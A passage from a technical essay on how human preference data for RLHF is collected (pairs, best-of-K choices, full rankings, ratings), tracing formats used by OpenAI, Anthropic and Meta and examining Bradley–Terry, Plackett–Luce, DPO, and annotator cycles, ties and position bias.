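Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, asked 600 crowd workers to judge ten well-known paintings in three ways. Workers rated each painting from one to five stars, scored each with any positive whole number, and compared all 45 pairs. Each comparison was quick, but the full set took longer than either kind of rating. Workers struggled most with the free choice of numbers, because they had to remember all their earlier answers to keep the scale consistent.

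Checco and Demartini then showed each worker the three rankings derived from that worker's own answers, without revealing which format had produced each one. Leaving out ties, 243 workers said the ranking from pairs matched their preferences best, 107 chose the one from stars and 98 the one from numbers. Workers tended to favour the format they had used last, but the ranking from pairs was the most popular whatever the order. The comparison was uneven because each worker gave 45 answers with pairs and only ten with stars, and five star levels cannot rank ten paintings without ties.

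Sorting software avoids many comparisons by using each answer to choose the next pair. In *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting*, Jang, Chang and colleagues (2022) tested this with two technicians who ranked 50 brain scans by how badly the patient's movement had spoiled the image. The researchers also counted the comparisons that one annotator needed for smaller and larger sets.

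| Scans | All possible pairs | Comparisons with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 435 | 105 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 209 on average |
| 70 | 2,415 | 310 |

With 50 scans, sorting cut the total time from 25.1 to 10.6 minutes. The time fell proportionally less than the number of comparisons because each comparison took longer, 3.2 seconds instead of 1.2. Jang and colleagues think a lighter workload may have made annotators less hurried. Sorting also tends to pair scans that are closer in rank, which probably take more thought to compare.

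The two technicians' rankings agreed with each other slightly more when they used sorting than when they compared every pair (0.77 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the sorting algorithm leaves tied scans in their original order. If both technicians started from the same order, ties would have made their rankings more alike without any real agreement about the scans. With only two annotators, the experiment is stronger evidence that sorting saves time than that it preserves accuracy.

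For the short lists typical of RLHF, sorting saves far fewer comparisons, perhaps only one out of six with four responses. Sorting produces a full ranking, so an annotator who can handle only two responses at a time can still rank them all. The developer must then decide whether the annotator should sort the responses with all of them in view, or software should sort them by showing the annotator one pair at a time.

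### More than two responses at once

In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) varied how many translations annotators saw together. Professional translators marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations and scored each translation from 0 to 100, with one to four on the screen at a time. Some translations appeared twice so that the researchers could check whether annotators agreed with themselves.

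| Translations on screen | Seconds per translated passage | Average difference between two annotators' scores | Average difference between one annotator's two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

Showing two translations instead of one saved a lot of time, but showing more than two saved little or no more. Annotators agreed with each other most when they saw three translations and were least consistent with themselves when they saw two. These results count against the view that people judge most reliably in pairs. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three. When they asked annotators how many translations they could handle at once, at most, two people said two, three said three and one said four.

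These annotators scored the translations rather than ranking them, so the experiment did not test ranking. Marking errors may also have made them read more closely than annotators who only rank.

Rankings could save time when responses are long, because annotators can make several judgements after reading each response once. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a difficult question, and 455 seconds, only 9% longer, when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked in both. Extra judgements therefore seem to take little time once someone has read the responses carefully. These timings do not show how accurate a ranking would be, and annotators would still have to read each additional response.

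Researchers sometimes ask people for long rankings of AI output. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), six crowd workers, selected through trial rounds, ranked 13 responses to each of 50 instructions. Other workers in the same project judged pairs, but their task was to answer questions designed to detect particular biases. Because both the workers and the tasks differed, the results cannot show which format is more reliable.

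None of these experiments had the same annotators compare AI responses in pairs and also give a full ranking of those responses. The evidence that pairwise comparisons work better than ratings is fairly good, though weaker for text than for images. It is little help in choosing between pairwise comparisons and full rankings, since both are relative judgements.

A direct test would need many judgements if the responses were close in reward. Suppose the reward gap is 0.5 and ranking makes impressions 38% noisier, which is the break-even point if ranking four responses takes as long as two comparisons. The share of annotators who pick the better response would then fall only from 62% to 59%. An experiment would need about 3,500 independent judgements in each format for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Minni and colleagues collected 80 judgements per format,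 while Zhao and colleagues collected 45,900 comparisons.

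## How human-feedback projects came to use pairs

The early RLHF projects described fairly fully what they asked annotators to do, and sometimes explained why. From 2017 to 2022, overlapping teams at OpenAI moved from pairwise comparisons to best-of-four choice, back to pairs, and then to full rankings. Their papers are the most direct evidence on the origin claim, as long as we separate the reasons they gave from reasons that seem plausible in hindsight.

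### Clips of robots and games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. An annotator watched two clips of behaviour, each one to two seconds long, then picked the better one, called them equal, or said they could not be compared. The researchers counted "equal" as half a win for each clip and discarded the pairs judged incomparable. Annotators took three to five seconds per answer on average. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour.

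The researchers preferred comparisons to absolute scores because they had found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily, especially when judging robot movements. They cite earlier work that used rankings but don't explain why they didn't use rankings themselves.

Christiano and colleagues also tested comparisons against scores without human judges. A program that knew the true reward either reported which clip had earned more or gave each clip's total. On the robot tasks, the comparisons worked much better. They think this is because the rewards varied widely in size, which made the totals hard for a network to predict. On the Atari games, they reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, and neither kind of feedback was consistently better. Comparisons can therefore be easier for a reward model to learn from even when the scores contain no human error.

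For the formula, they took the Bradley–Terry model and likened it to the Elo ratings of chess players. They made one change, which was to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, because some mistakes happen however obvious the answer is. The predicted chance of picking the better clip becomes

0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.05

At a reward gap of 6, the correction lowers the prediction from 99.75% to 94.8%, so one careless click on an easy pair distorts the fit much less. At a gap of 0.2, where the preference is subtle, it barely changes the prediction, from 55.0% to 54.5%.

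Pairs were already familiar in this field. Christiano and colleagues say their way of asking for feedback closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, which also used preferences between short stretches of behaviour. They also had little to gain from a faster format, since they estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, close to the $25 they spent on computing.

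"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that people needed a while just to understand what was happening in a very short clip. For longer clips, the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. The initial time needed to understand what is being judged became more important when researchers turned to text, where much of it is spent reading the prompt.

### From the best of four to pairs of summaries

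In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful or descriptive style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They showed annotators four responses and asked them to pick the best. They said that showing more responses spreads the time an annotator spends reading and understanding the prompt over all of them.

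"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" fitted people's choices with the best-of-four formula, which is the first factor of the Plackett–Luce model. One of the first projects to apply RLHF to a large language model therefore used neither pairs nor the two-item formula. A footnote explains that the project did not ask for absolute numbers because people in early experiments struggled to make consistent fine distinctions that way, which was also the argument made in 2017.

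The researchers agreed with each other on the best of four responses about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired annotators 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They attributed some of the disagreement to pairs of similar responses, which were common because the responses often came from a single model.

These percentages look worse than they are, because two people are less likely to agree on the best of four responses than on the better of two. Suppose that two people follow the Plackett–Luce model with the same scores and agree on the best of four 60% of the time. They would agree on about 66% of pairs if one response is best and the other three are equally good, and on about 80% if the four scores are evenly spaced.

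*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) went back to pairs. Annotators read two summaries of a Reddit post without having seen the post and wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which helped to reveal ambiguities. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The published dataset has 64,832 comparisons.

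Stiennon and colleagues do not say why the number of responses fell from four to two. They were unhappy with the quality of the 2019 annotations and describe two changes they made to improve it. They sent out comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, and they trained their annotators closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Showing fewer responses is not one of the changes they list. In a footnote, they argue for comparisons over rating scales, but again not over rankings.

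On a subset of the data whose summaries all came from the same small model, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Annotators' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest. The researchers' agreement with each other rose to about 95% after they discussed the comparisons, so discussion can settle at least some of the ordinary disagreement.

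Even with only two summaries to compare, annotators still had to weigh accuracy against coverage, as a hard pair from the paper shows. The original post is by someone anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without a mother, and about the choice of bridesmaids. One summary covers both worries but misstates the first. The other is accurate but mentions only a fear of crying and offending the future mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the first summary and three chose the second.

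Stiennon and colleagues trained the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. They trace this approach to research on ranking search results, where engineers had learned from people's explicit judgements and clicks. By 2020 the formula was already a standard machine-learning tool for turning preferences into scores.

### InstructGPT's rankings

OpenAI collected full rankings for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* says was done "to speed up comparison collection". A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training set yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

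OpenAI's use of rankings is the main counterexample to the idea that developers use pairs because annotators cannot rank. Its annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, whose answers OpenAI did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI chose the first group partly for how well their rankings matched the researchers' own, but the second group took no such test, so selection does not explain the result. Of the 19 people who answered a survey, 18 found the work enjoyable and six found it repetitive, but the survey covered the whole job, not just ranking.

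The interface may have made ranking easier. In one evaluation task, annotators read and scored each response separately before ranking the responses on the last page. The instructions for the final evaluations also told annotators to mark some hard cases as ties. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* shows that people can produce usable rankings, but it does not show how many errors the format adds, because it does not compare these rankings with direct comparisons of the same responses.

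The rankings did cause a problem in training, though it was unrelated to people's ability to rank. At first the developers shuffled the pairs from all the prompts into one list and trained on them in turn. After a single pass, the reward model had overfitted, meaning it had adapted too closely to its training data and predicted new judgements poorly.

The cause was repetition, since each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. Shuffling scatters those pairs through the list, so the network is trained on the same text up to eight separate times, much as if the developers had gone through the data eight times. A large network can then lower its loss by memorising which texts usually win, without learning what makes them good.

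The developers fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together.

1. The reward model scores each of the K responses once.
2. The developers use these K scores to calculate the Bradley–Terry loss for every pair, and average the results.
3. The network makes one adjustment based on the average.

If an annotator ranks the bread responses B, C, A, D while the reward model still gives all four the same score, each pair pushes the winner up by 0.5 and the loser down by 0.5. B wins all three of its pairs and totals +1.5, while C totals +0.5, A −0.5 and D −1.5. Dividing by the six pairs gives +0.25, +0.08, −0.08 and −0.25. All four scores move in one step, and the network is updated on each text only once per pass.

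The reward model now predicted new judgements much better. Training also took less computation, because the network processed each response once instead of once for every pair that contained it. As a side effect, every prompt got the same weight, although longer rankings contain more information.

InstructGPT's developers present their loss as an extension of the one from 2020. They do not explain why they didn't fit the Plackett–Luce model to the full rankings. The most likely reason is that they already had a loss for pairs that worked.

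### Pairs in conversations

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected Anthropic's comparisons during conversations. A crowd worker wrote a message, saw two responses, and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In the part on harmful requests, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response.

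Bai and colleagues chose dialogue because they wanted an intuitive and familiar task. They do not say why they showed workers two responses instead of four, but pairs have practical advantages in a conversation. The dialogue can continue from only one response, so most of a ranking would concern responses that the worker is about to leave behind. The two responses can also come from different models, so the same choices can be used to compare the models by how often people prefer them. Bai and colleagues used such choices to give their models Elo scores, on which a reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 points.

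Workers could indicate how strong their preference was. The researchers dropped every comparison with the weakest available strength, kept no ties, and treated the rest as plain wins of equal weight. They ended up with about 162,000 comparisons. In a sample of about 320, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, which they call poor.

| Project | Format | Whose judgements | Agreement | Expected from guessing |
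|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four | Researchers with each other | 60% | 25% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four | Researchers with annotators | 38% and 46% | 25% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Pairs | Researchers with each other | 73% | 50% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Pairs | Researchers with annotators | 77% | 50% |
| InstructGPT | Full rankings | Annotators with each other | 73% and 77% | 50%, if counted by pairs |
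| Bai and colleagues | Pairs | Researchers with annotators | 63% | 50% |

The table doesn't show that rankings produce less agreement than pairs. But the reliability claim can't be settled from these figures, because the projects differed in their prompts, their annotators and the models that wrote the responses. A ranking of nine also contains many pairs that are far apart and easy to agree on, while the 73% and 77% for summaries come from pairs written by a single model. InstructGPT's figures could therefore be high even if annotators often disagreed about responses next to each other in the ranking.

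Bai and colleagues also checked whether the Bradley–Terry formula's probabilities were accurate. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, the share of correct predictions at each difference in reward between the two responses closely matched the formula's curve. This supports the formula, though the researchers had already removed the weakest preferences from the data. The reward model was less accurate when both responses had high scores, and the researchers give as one reason that such responses tend to be close in quality. As AI systems improve, more comparisons will be of this kind.

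### More prompts or more responses

Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons of two responses for its language model, as *Llama 2* (2023) describes. Each comparison had one of four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta chose pairs mainly to cover a wider range of prompts. *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2024) describes this as a decision about whether to spend a limited annotation budget on more prompts or on more responses to each prompt. In this account, projects with several responses per prompt, such as InstructGPT, are the ones that help a model distinguish subtle differences, which is close to the opposite of the common explanation for pairs.

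Text length helps explain why the choice looked different for chat. According to *Llama 2*, OpenAI's summarisation data averaged 336 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the prompt and 35 in each response, while Meta's own data averaged 31 in the latest prompt and 234 in each response.

| Data | Tokens to read for one pair | Tokens to read for a ranking of four | Extra reading |
|---|---|---|---|
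| OpenAI's summaries | 406 | 476 | 17% |
| Meta's conversations | 500 | 968 | 94% |

These totals leave out the earlier turns of a conversation, which the annotator has already read. If ranking adds no noise, a ranking of four close responses provides as much information as up to 3.8 comparisons. An annotator who ranks would then provide about three times as much information per token read as one who compares pairs for summaries, and about twice as much for conversations. The reduction in reading that led to best-of-four choice in 2019 is much smaller in chat, where the responses are long and the prompts short. For the same amount of reading, Meta could have collected either one ranking or almost two pairs on different prompts. A reward model has to work on prompts that were not in its training data, so a second prompt may well be more useful than a precise order for the first. In 2024, *Scaling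 Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models* noted that direct comparisons of the two strategies were lacking.

Even when trained on pairs, the reward model had trouble judging between responses of similar quality. On Meta's helpfulness data, it predicted the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time when the annotator had rated one response significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when the annotator had chosen the lowest grade of preference. Meta's developers thought accuracy on clearly different responses mattered most for improving the final system.

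Meta went further with its next model, training only on comparisons in the top two grades and discarding pairs of similar responses, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Anthropic had likewise dropped its weakest preferences. Since both companies discarded many of the subtle comparisons they collected, they probably did not choose pairs for their ability to capture subtle preferences. Discarding such comparisons is not always best, though. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence judgements were less useful than confident ones but still made the reward model more accurate.

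### Reasons given and reasons inferred

| Project | What annotators did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Compared two clips | People are more consistent than with absolute scores |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Picked the best of four | Spreads the cost of reading the prompt |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Compared two summaries | Earlier research favoured comparisons over rating scales |
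| InstructGPT | Ranked four to nine responses | Speeds up collection |
| Bai and colleagues | Compared two responses at each turn | None for pairs; dialogue is intuitive and familiar |
| *Llama 2* | Compared two responses, with four grades | More varied prompts |

These projects' developers never say that they chose pairs because people rank badly. They may have thought so, but when they discuss reliability, they argue against scores.

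Another likely reason, which the papers do not state, is that almost any preference judgement can be recorded as pairs. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers align their models, notes that Anthropic first trained its reward models on comparisons derived from websites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit, where users' votes indicate which texts they prefer. Meta's developers pooled their own comparisons with public datasets, including more than a million pairs from Stack Exchange, about 36% of all the comparisons they list. They could mix votes, graded comparisons and rankings split into pairs because each had a chosen and a rejected response. Once several public datasets had this form, a developer who collected something else would have had to convert it or give up the shared data and code. This would better explain why the convention lasted than how it began.

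### Why direct preference optimisation does not require pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, gave developers another reason to fit the Bradley–Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used methods of its kind.

The derivation starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is a high reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the trained system gives response y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) for the starting model's probability, and β for the strength of the penalty. The system that best meets the goal is

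π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

It starts from the original probabilities and raises those of responses with a high reward r. Dividing by Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) spells out this term as

Z(x) = sum over all possible y of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β)

No computer can calculate the sum exactly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. Even estimating it takes a lot of computation. DPO avoids the sum in four steps.

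1. Rearrange the first equation to express the reward through the probabilities: r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
2. Write this down for the chosen response and for the rejected one, and subtract. Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response, so β log Z(x) is the same in both lines and disappears.
3. Put the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, which needs nothing else.
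4. Adjust the system's probabilities to minimise the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

With s for the part of the reward that remains, β log(π/π_ref), the loss is

loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(s_chosen − s_rejected))))

Suppose that training doubles the probability of response B and halves that of D. The two logarithms are then 0.69 and −0.69. With β at 0.1, the value Meta used for Llama 3, the implied reward gap is 0.1 × 1.39, or 0.14, and the predicted chance that an annotator prefers B is 53%. For a gap of 2, the odds of B against D would have to grow by a factor of almost 500 million. If the whole change came from B and B were 200 tokens long, the probability of each token would have to rise by only about 10%.

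This derivation can give the impression that DPO works only with pairs. The same term also cancels in a full ranking. In the Plackett–Luce model, the chance that A comes first among A, B and C is exp(r_A) divided by exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_C). Each reward is s plus the same constant c, which stands for β log Z(x), so

exp(s_A + c) / (exp(s_A + c) + exp(s_B + c) + exp(s_C + c)) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B) + exp(s_C))

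because exp(c) is a factor of every term, above and below the line. The later choices in the ranking work in the same way. *Direct Preference Optimization* itself includes a version for rankings, in an appendix, and *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) repeats the argument.

If an annotator gives a single response a 4 out of 5, log Z(x) does not cancel, because predicting the rating requires the reward itself, which includes that term. The term also remains when annotators compare responses to different prompts, since each prompt has its own Z. DPO therefore gives developers a mathematical reason to collect relative judgements of responses to the same prompt, whether as pairs, best-of-K choices or rankings.

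DPO probably strengthened the convention of using pairs, although it appeared in 2023, too late to have started it. Its main formula is for pairs, so developers could immediately apply it to the pairs they already had. For Llama 3, Meta's developers tried both DPO and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT, and found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better. Theorists still start from the DPO formula. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) begins with the same Bradley–Terry substitution, although it treats the equivalence of DPO and RLHF as conditional.

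### Where developers still use human pairs

People no longer provide all the judgements. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used AI feedback for harmlessness. Two years later, Meta combined several kinds of judge for Llama 3.

| Judge | Form of the judgement | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Picked the better of two responses, with a grade, and sometimes edited it | Training the reward model and DPO |
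| Reward model | Scored 10 to 30 responses to a prompt | Choosing the best as a training example |
| Earlier versions of Llama 3 | Scored code 0 or 1 for correctness and for style; scored general English on a three-point scale | Filtering training examples |
| Programs | Checked code for errors and ran tests on it | Filtering and correcting solutions |

About 82% of the human comparisons concerned general English, 7% coding, 6% reasoning and tool use, and 5% other languages. The editing step produced some rankings of three, with the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. Annotators did not have to sort the three responses, because they had made the top one themselves by improving the chosen one.

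The AI judges scored each response separately against a rubric, a short list of criteria such as accuracy, following instructions and tone. A program that runs a test also judges one solution at a time. Absolute judgements are practical here because the standard is explicit and the judge can apply it in the same way to every response. But they also have failings. Scores from the reward model and the AI judge often disagreed, and Meta's developers found that they identified good examples best by accepting any that either one rated highly. When they first kept only code with perfect scores, performance fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many difficult problems.

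People were still comparing responses for new public datasets after that, including *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human preferences across a variety of tasks and languages. But many developers publish few details of their preference data, so it is uncertain how much human pairs contribute to the newest systems, compared with rubrics, AI judges and automatic checks. Lambert thinks human preferences are now used mainly for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, which fits the division of labour in Llama 3. If this is right, automatic checks have taken over many of the questions with clear answers, and subtle preferences make up a larger share of what annotators still judge.

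## Checks on single judgements: cycles, ties and context

Giving each response a single score assumes that annotators' choices follow certain rules. Lambert argues in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that human preferences satisfy essentially none of the classical conditions for such scoring, because they change over time, depend on context and framing, and can form cycles when choices are complex. How much each failure matters depends on how common it is in judgements of AI output and how much it distorts the scores.

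### Cycles

If an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two times out of three, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score. It therefore predicts 50% for every pair when the true figure is 67%, and more data will not correct the error. Fang and colleagues explain that ten responses have 45 pairwise probabilities, which the model must produce from only nine independent numbers. It can do so only if, whenever A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two figures.

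An annotator could produce a cycle by changing criteria between pairs, as Tversky's participants did with gambles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes test data built by switching criteria in this way, using responses rated separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Such constructed data do not show how often annotators switch criteria.

Counting cycles in human data is hard because one annotator must judge all three pairs among three responses to the same prompt. Pairs split from rankings, like those in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), can't be used for this because they never contain cycles. Pooling several people's answers can create cycles even when each person is consistent, so a cycle in pooled data is not evidence of an inconsistent annotator. Suppose that three annotators rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer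 A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this old voting paradox to show that no reward model can represent some group preferences.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking annotators for cycles in their own comparisons, which costs less than asking them the same questions twice. However, the check needs a lot of data. An annotator with the two-in-three cycle above gives circular answers to 33% of triples, compared with 25% for someone tossing a coin, and telling the two apart reliably would take about 220 triples.

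Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed AI models, provides some indirect human evidence. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million of its votes and found that allowing for cycles hardly improved predictions of new votes. Cycles therefore do not seem to be a major reason why Bradley–Terry mispredicts contests between whole models, although individual cycles could cancel out across the many people and prompts behind the votes.

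Researchers have measured cycle rates directly for AI judges, but these figures should not be used as estimates of human rates. In comparisons of long answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for a small Llama 3 model on other data. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that judges produced more cycles but chose more accurately when they wrote out their reasoning before comparing two responses, so a low cycle rate does not by itself show good judgement.

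### Ties and close pairs

When an annotator has no preference between two responses, a forced choice still records one. If the annotator picks at random, this does little harm over a large dataset because the choices in each direction cancel out. Following a habit, such as picking the longer response, does more harm because the reward model learns the habit.

People often choose a tie when they can. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) report in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that Arena voters choose a tie about 19% of the time and rate both answers as bad another 17% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored information about them. They judged 18% of the pairs "about the same", even though the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences.

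Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, offered no tie option, to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look harder for small differences. There is some support for this choice, since annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating. But in 22% of all the tasks the researchers kept, the annotators' answers averaged out to no preference, and Wang and colleagues left those pairs out of training.

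Developers who record ties must decide how to handle them. The AI company Cohere counts a tie as half a win in its human evaluations, according to *Command A* (2025), and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the same practice for Arena. Suppose that annotators slightly favour B over C, with 40 preferring B, 30 preferring C and 30 calling a tie. Dropping the ties gives a reward gap of 0.29, and counting them as half-wins gives 0.20, which is almost a third smaller.

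A vote that both answers are bad differs from an ordinary tie because it also depends on the voter's standards. Chen and colleagues tracked votes on pairs of unchanged models. In 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet in 2024, when most people voted, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend. This is good evidence that relative judgements hold steady while absolute ones drift. Counting "both are bad" votes as half-wins can therefore distort the fitted gap between two models. If the stronger model wins 60% of the votes that name a winner and 19% of votes are ties, the rise in "both are bad" votes would shrink the gap from 0.26 to 0.23, even if the models and people's preference between them stayed the same.

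Asking the same person twice measures noise more directly. Ten participants in the memory study judged 75 of their pairs again three days later.

| Strength of the original preference | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

If every pair had the same reward gap and nobody switched to a tie, 68% agreement would mean that people pick their usual favourite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The same calculation gives 71% for slight preferences and 85% for strong ones. This fits the idea that people are less consistent on close pairs, but with so few judgements the difference is not statistically significant.

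Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, found much higher consistency. They evaluated 30 models in ten Indian languages and repeated 10% of the pairs with the responses in the opposite order. People were more than 90% consistent on average. Many of these pairs were probably easy, because some of the models had little training in Indian languages and consistently came last. Repeat consistency therefore depends heavily on which pairs a researcher repeats, so a single figure for human reliability would mean little.

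Inconsistent answers can also have different causes. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on. They distinguish this from having no preference, and from choices that follow irrelevant details such as wording or order. A model with random errors treats all three alike. In one example, which uses ratings rather than comparisons, an annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. The researchers chose such cases for their inconsistency, so the cases do not show how common the problem is.

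Asking annotators for reasons may not reveal which choices are stable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between responses and then explain each choice on a separate page, which sometimes showed the response they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of 200 swaps. Some may have forgotten the wording, since the page showed only one response, but many justified a choice they had not made.

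Position seems to matter most when the preference is slight. In the data from Wang and colleagues, annotators rated the second response slightly better in 18.5% of tasks and the first slightly better in 14.8%. For stronger preferences, the figures were nearly equal, at 23.1% and 21.7%. Better models may have written more of the second responses, so position might explain only part of the difference. If position explained all of the difference, being shown second would have the same effect as a reward advantage of about 0.22. That is as large as the gap between bread responses B and C, so annotators who saw C second would choose it over B about half the time.

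Shuffling the order, as Cohere does, removes most of the position bias. With a true gap of 0.2 in B's favour and a position effect of 0.22, annotators pick B 60% of the time when it comes second and just under 50% when it comes first. The average is 54.9%, compared with the 55.0% expected without a position effect.

### Near-copies and larger menus

Suppose an annotator sees three equally good responses: B, a copy of B with two words changed, and D. The Plackett–Luce model gives each a one-third chance of being picked as best. But a person who treats B and its copy as one answer will first choose between two kinds of answer, and so pick D half the time and one of the other two responses the rest of the time.

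Pairwise comparisons cannot reveal this failure. The annotator splits evenly between B and its copy, between B and D, and between the copy and D, so Bradley–Terry fits perfectly with three equal scores. The failure appears only when all three are offered together. Adding the copy then raises the odds of D over B from even to two to one, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The economist Gérard Debreu made the same point in 1960 with two recordings of one piece of music.

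The format and the formula therefore affect D's score even if the annotator's tastes stay the same. The table assumes that the annotator always ranks the copies next to each other.

| Judgements and formula | D's score relative to each copy |
|---|---|
| Separate pairs, Bradley–Terry | 0 |
| Best-of-three choices, Plackett–Luce | +0.69 |
| Full rankings fitted whole, Plackett–Luce | −0.25 |
| Full rankings split into all pairs, Bradley–Terry | 0 |

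D does worse in whole rankings because whenever one copy comes first, the other comes second, and the model counts this as a loss for D. Splitting the rankings into pairs avoids the problem, so a developer who collects several samples from one AI system, some of them nearly identical, has a reason to split them regardless of how well people rank.

Near-copies can still cause problems in pairwise comparisons if one is slightly better. People then judge them on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more often than its overall score implies. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on Arena by checking votes between related models against the Bradley–Terry predictions.

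| Relation between the two models | Actual gap as a multiple of the predicted gap | Ties, including "both are bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 44% |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 43% |
| Unrelated | 1 (the reference) | 35% |

For example, the larger version of Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of votes, excluding ties, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Thurstone's general law offers a natural explanation, because it allows the two impressions to be correlated. If near-copies share most of their peculiarities, the errors in judging them largely cancel out, and the difference between them is clearer. A multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.47. The multiplier for versions depends on how ties are treated, and falls to 1.19 when a tie counts as half a win.

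RLHF datasets often pair two samples from the same system, so the responses are about as closely related as they can be. If the Arena result applies to these pairs, annotators tell such responses apart better than the formula predicts, but they also call more ties. Bakshi and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis, because an Arena score describes a model across many prompts, while a reward model scores one response to one prompt. Differences between voters could also produce the effect.

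Bakshi and colleagues also tested choices among three answers, but with AI judges instead of people. When they pooled the choices over many prompts, adding a near-copy of one answer took votes mostly from that answer. Within a single prompt, the shift was smaller and was clear for only two of the four judges.

### Mistakes on easy pairs

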